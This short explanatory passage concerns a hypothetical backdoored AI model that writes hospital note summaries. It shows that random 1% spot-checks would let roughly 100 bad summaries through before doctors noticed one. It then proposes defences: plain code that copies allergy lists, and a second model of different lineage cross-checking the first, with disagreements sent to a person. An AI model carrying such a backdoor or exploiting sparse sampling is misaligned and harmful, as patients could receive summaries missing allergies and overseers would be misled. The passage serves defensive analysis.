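Doctors checking a sample of summaries would be slow to notice the backdoor. If the hospital summarises 2,000 notes a day, 1 in 1,000 triggers the backdoor and doctors check a random 1% of the summaries, they will come across a bad one about once every 50 days. The model will write about 100 bad summaries in that time.

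Ordinary software can do better if the hospital's database stores allergies as a list, because a short program can copy that list to the top of every summary without involving the model. The program can also copy current prescriptions and doses, and programmers can read and test it in full. The hospital would still depend on the model for allergies that appear only in a doctor's free-text notes, but it could run a second model on those notes and send any disagreement to a person. The Australian guidance recommends comparing several models in this way for higher-risk uses. The second model should have different ancestors from the first, or both may leave out the same allergy.
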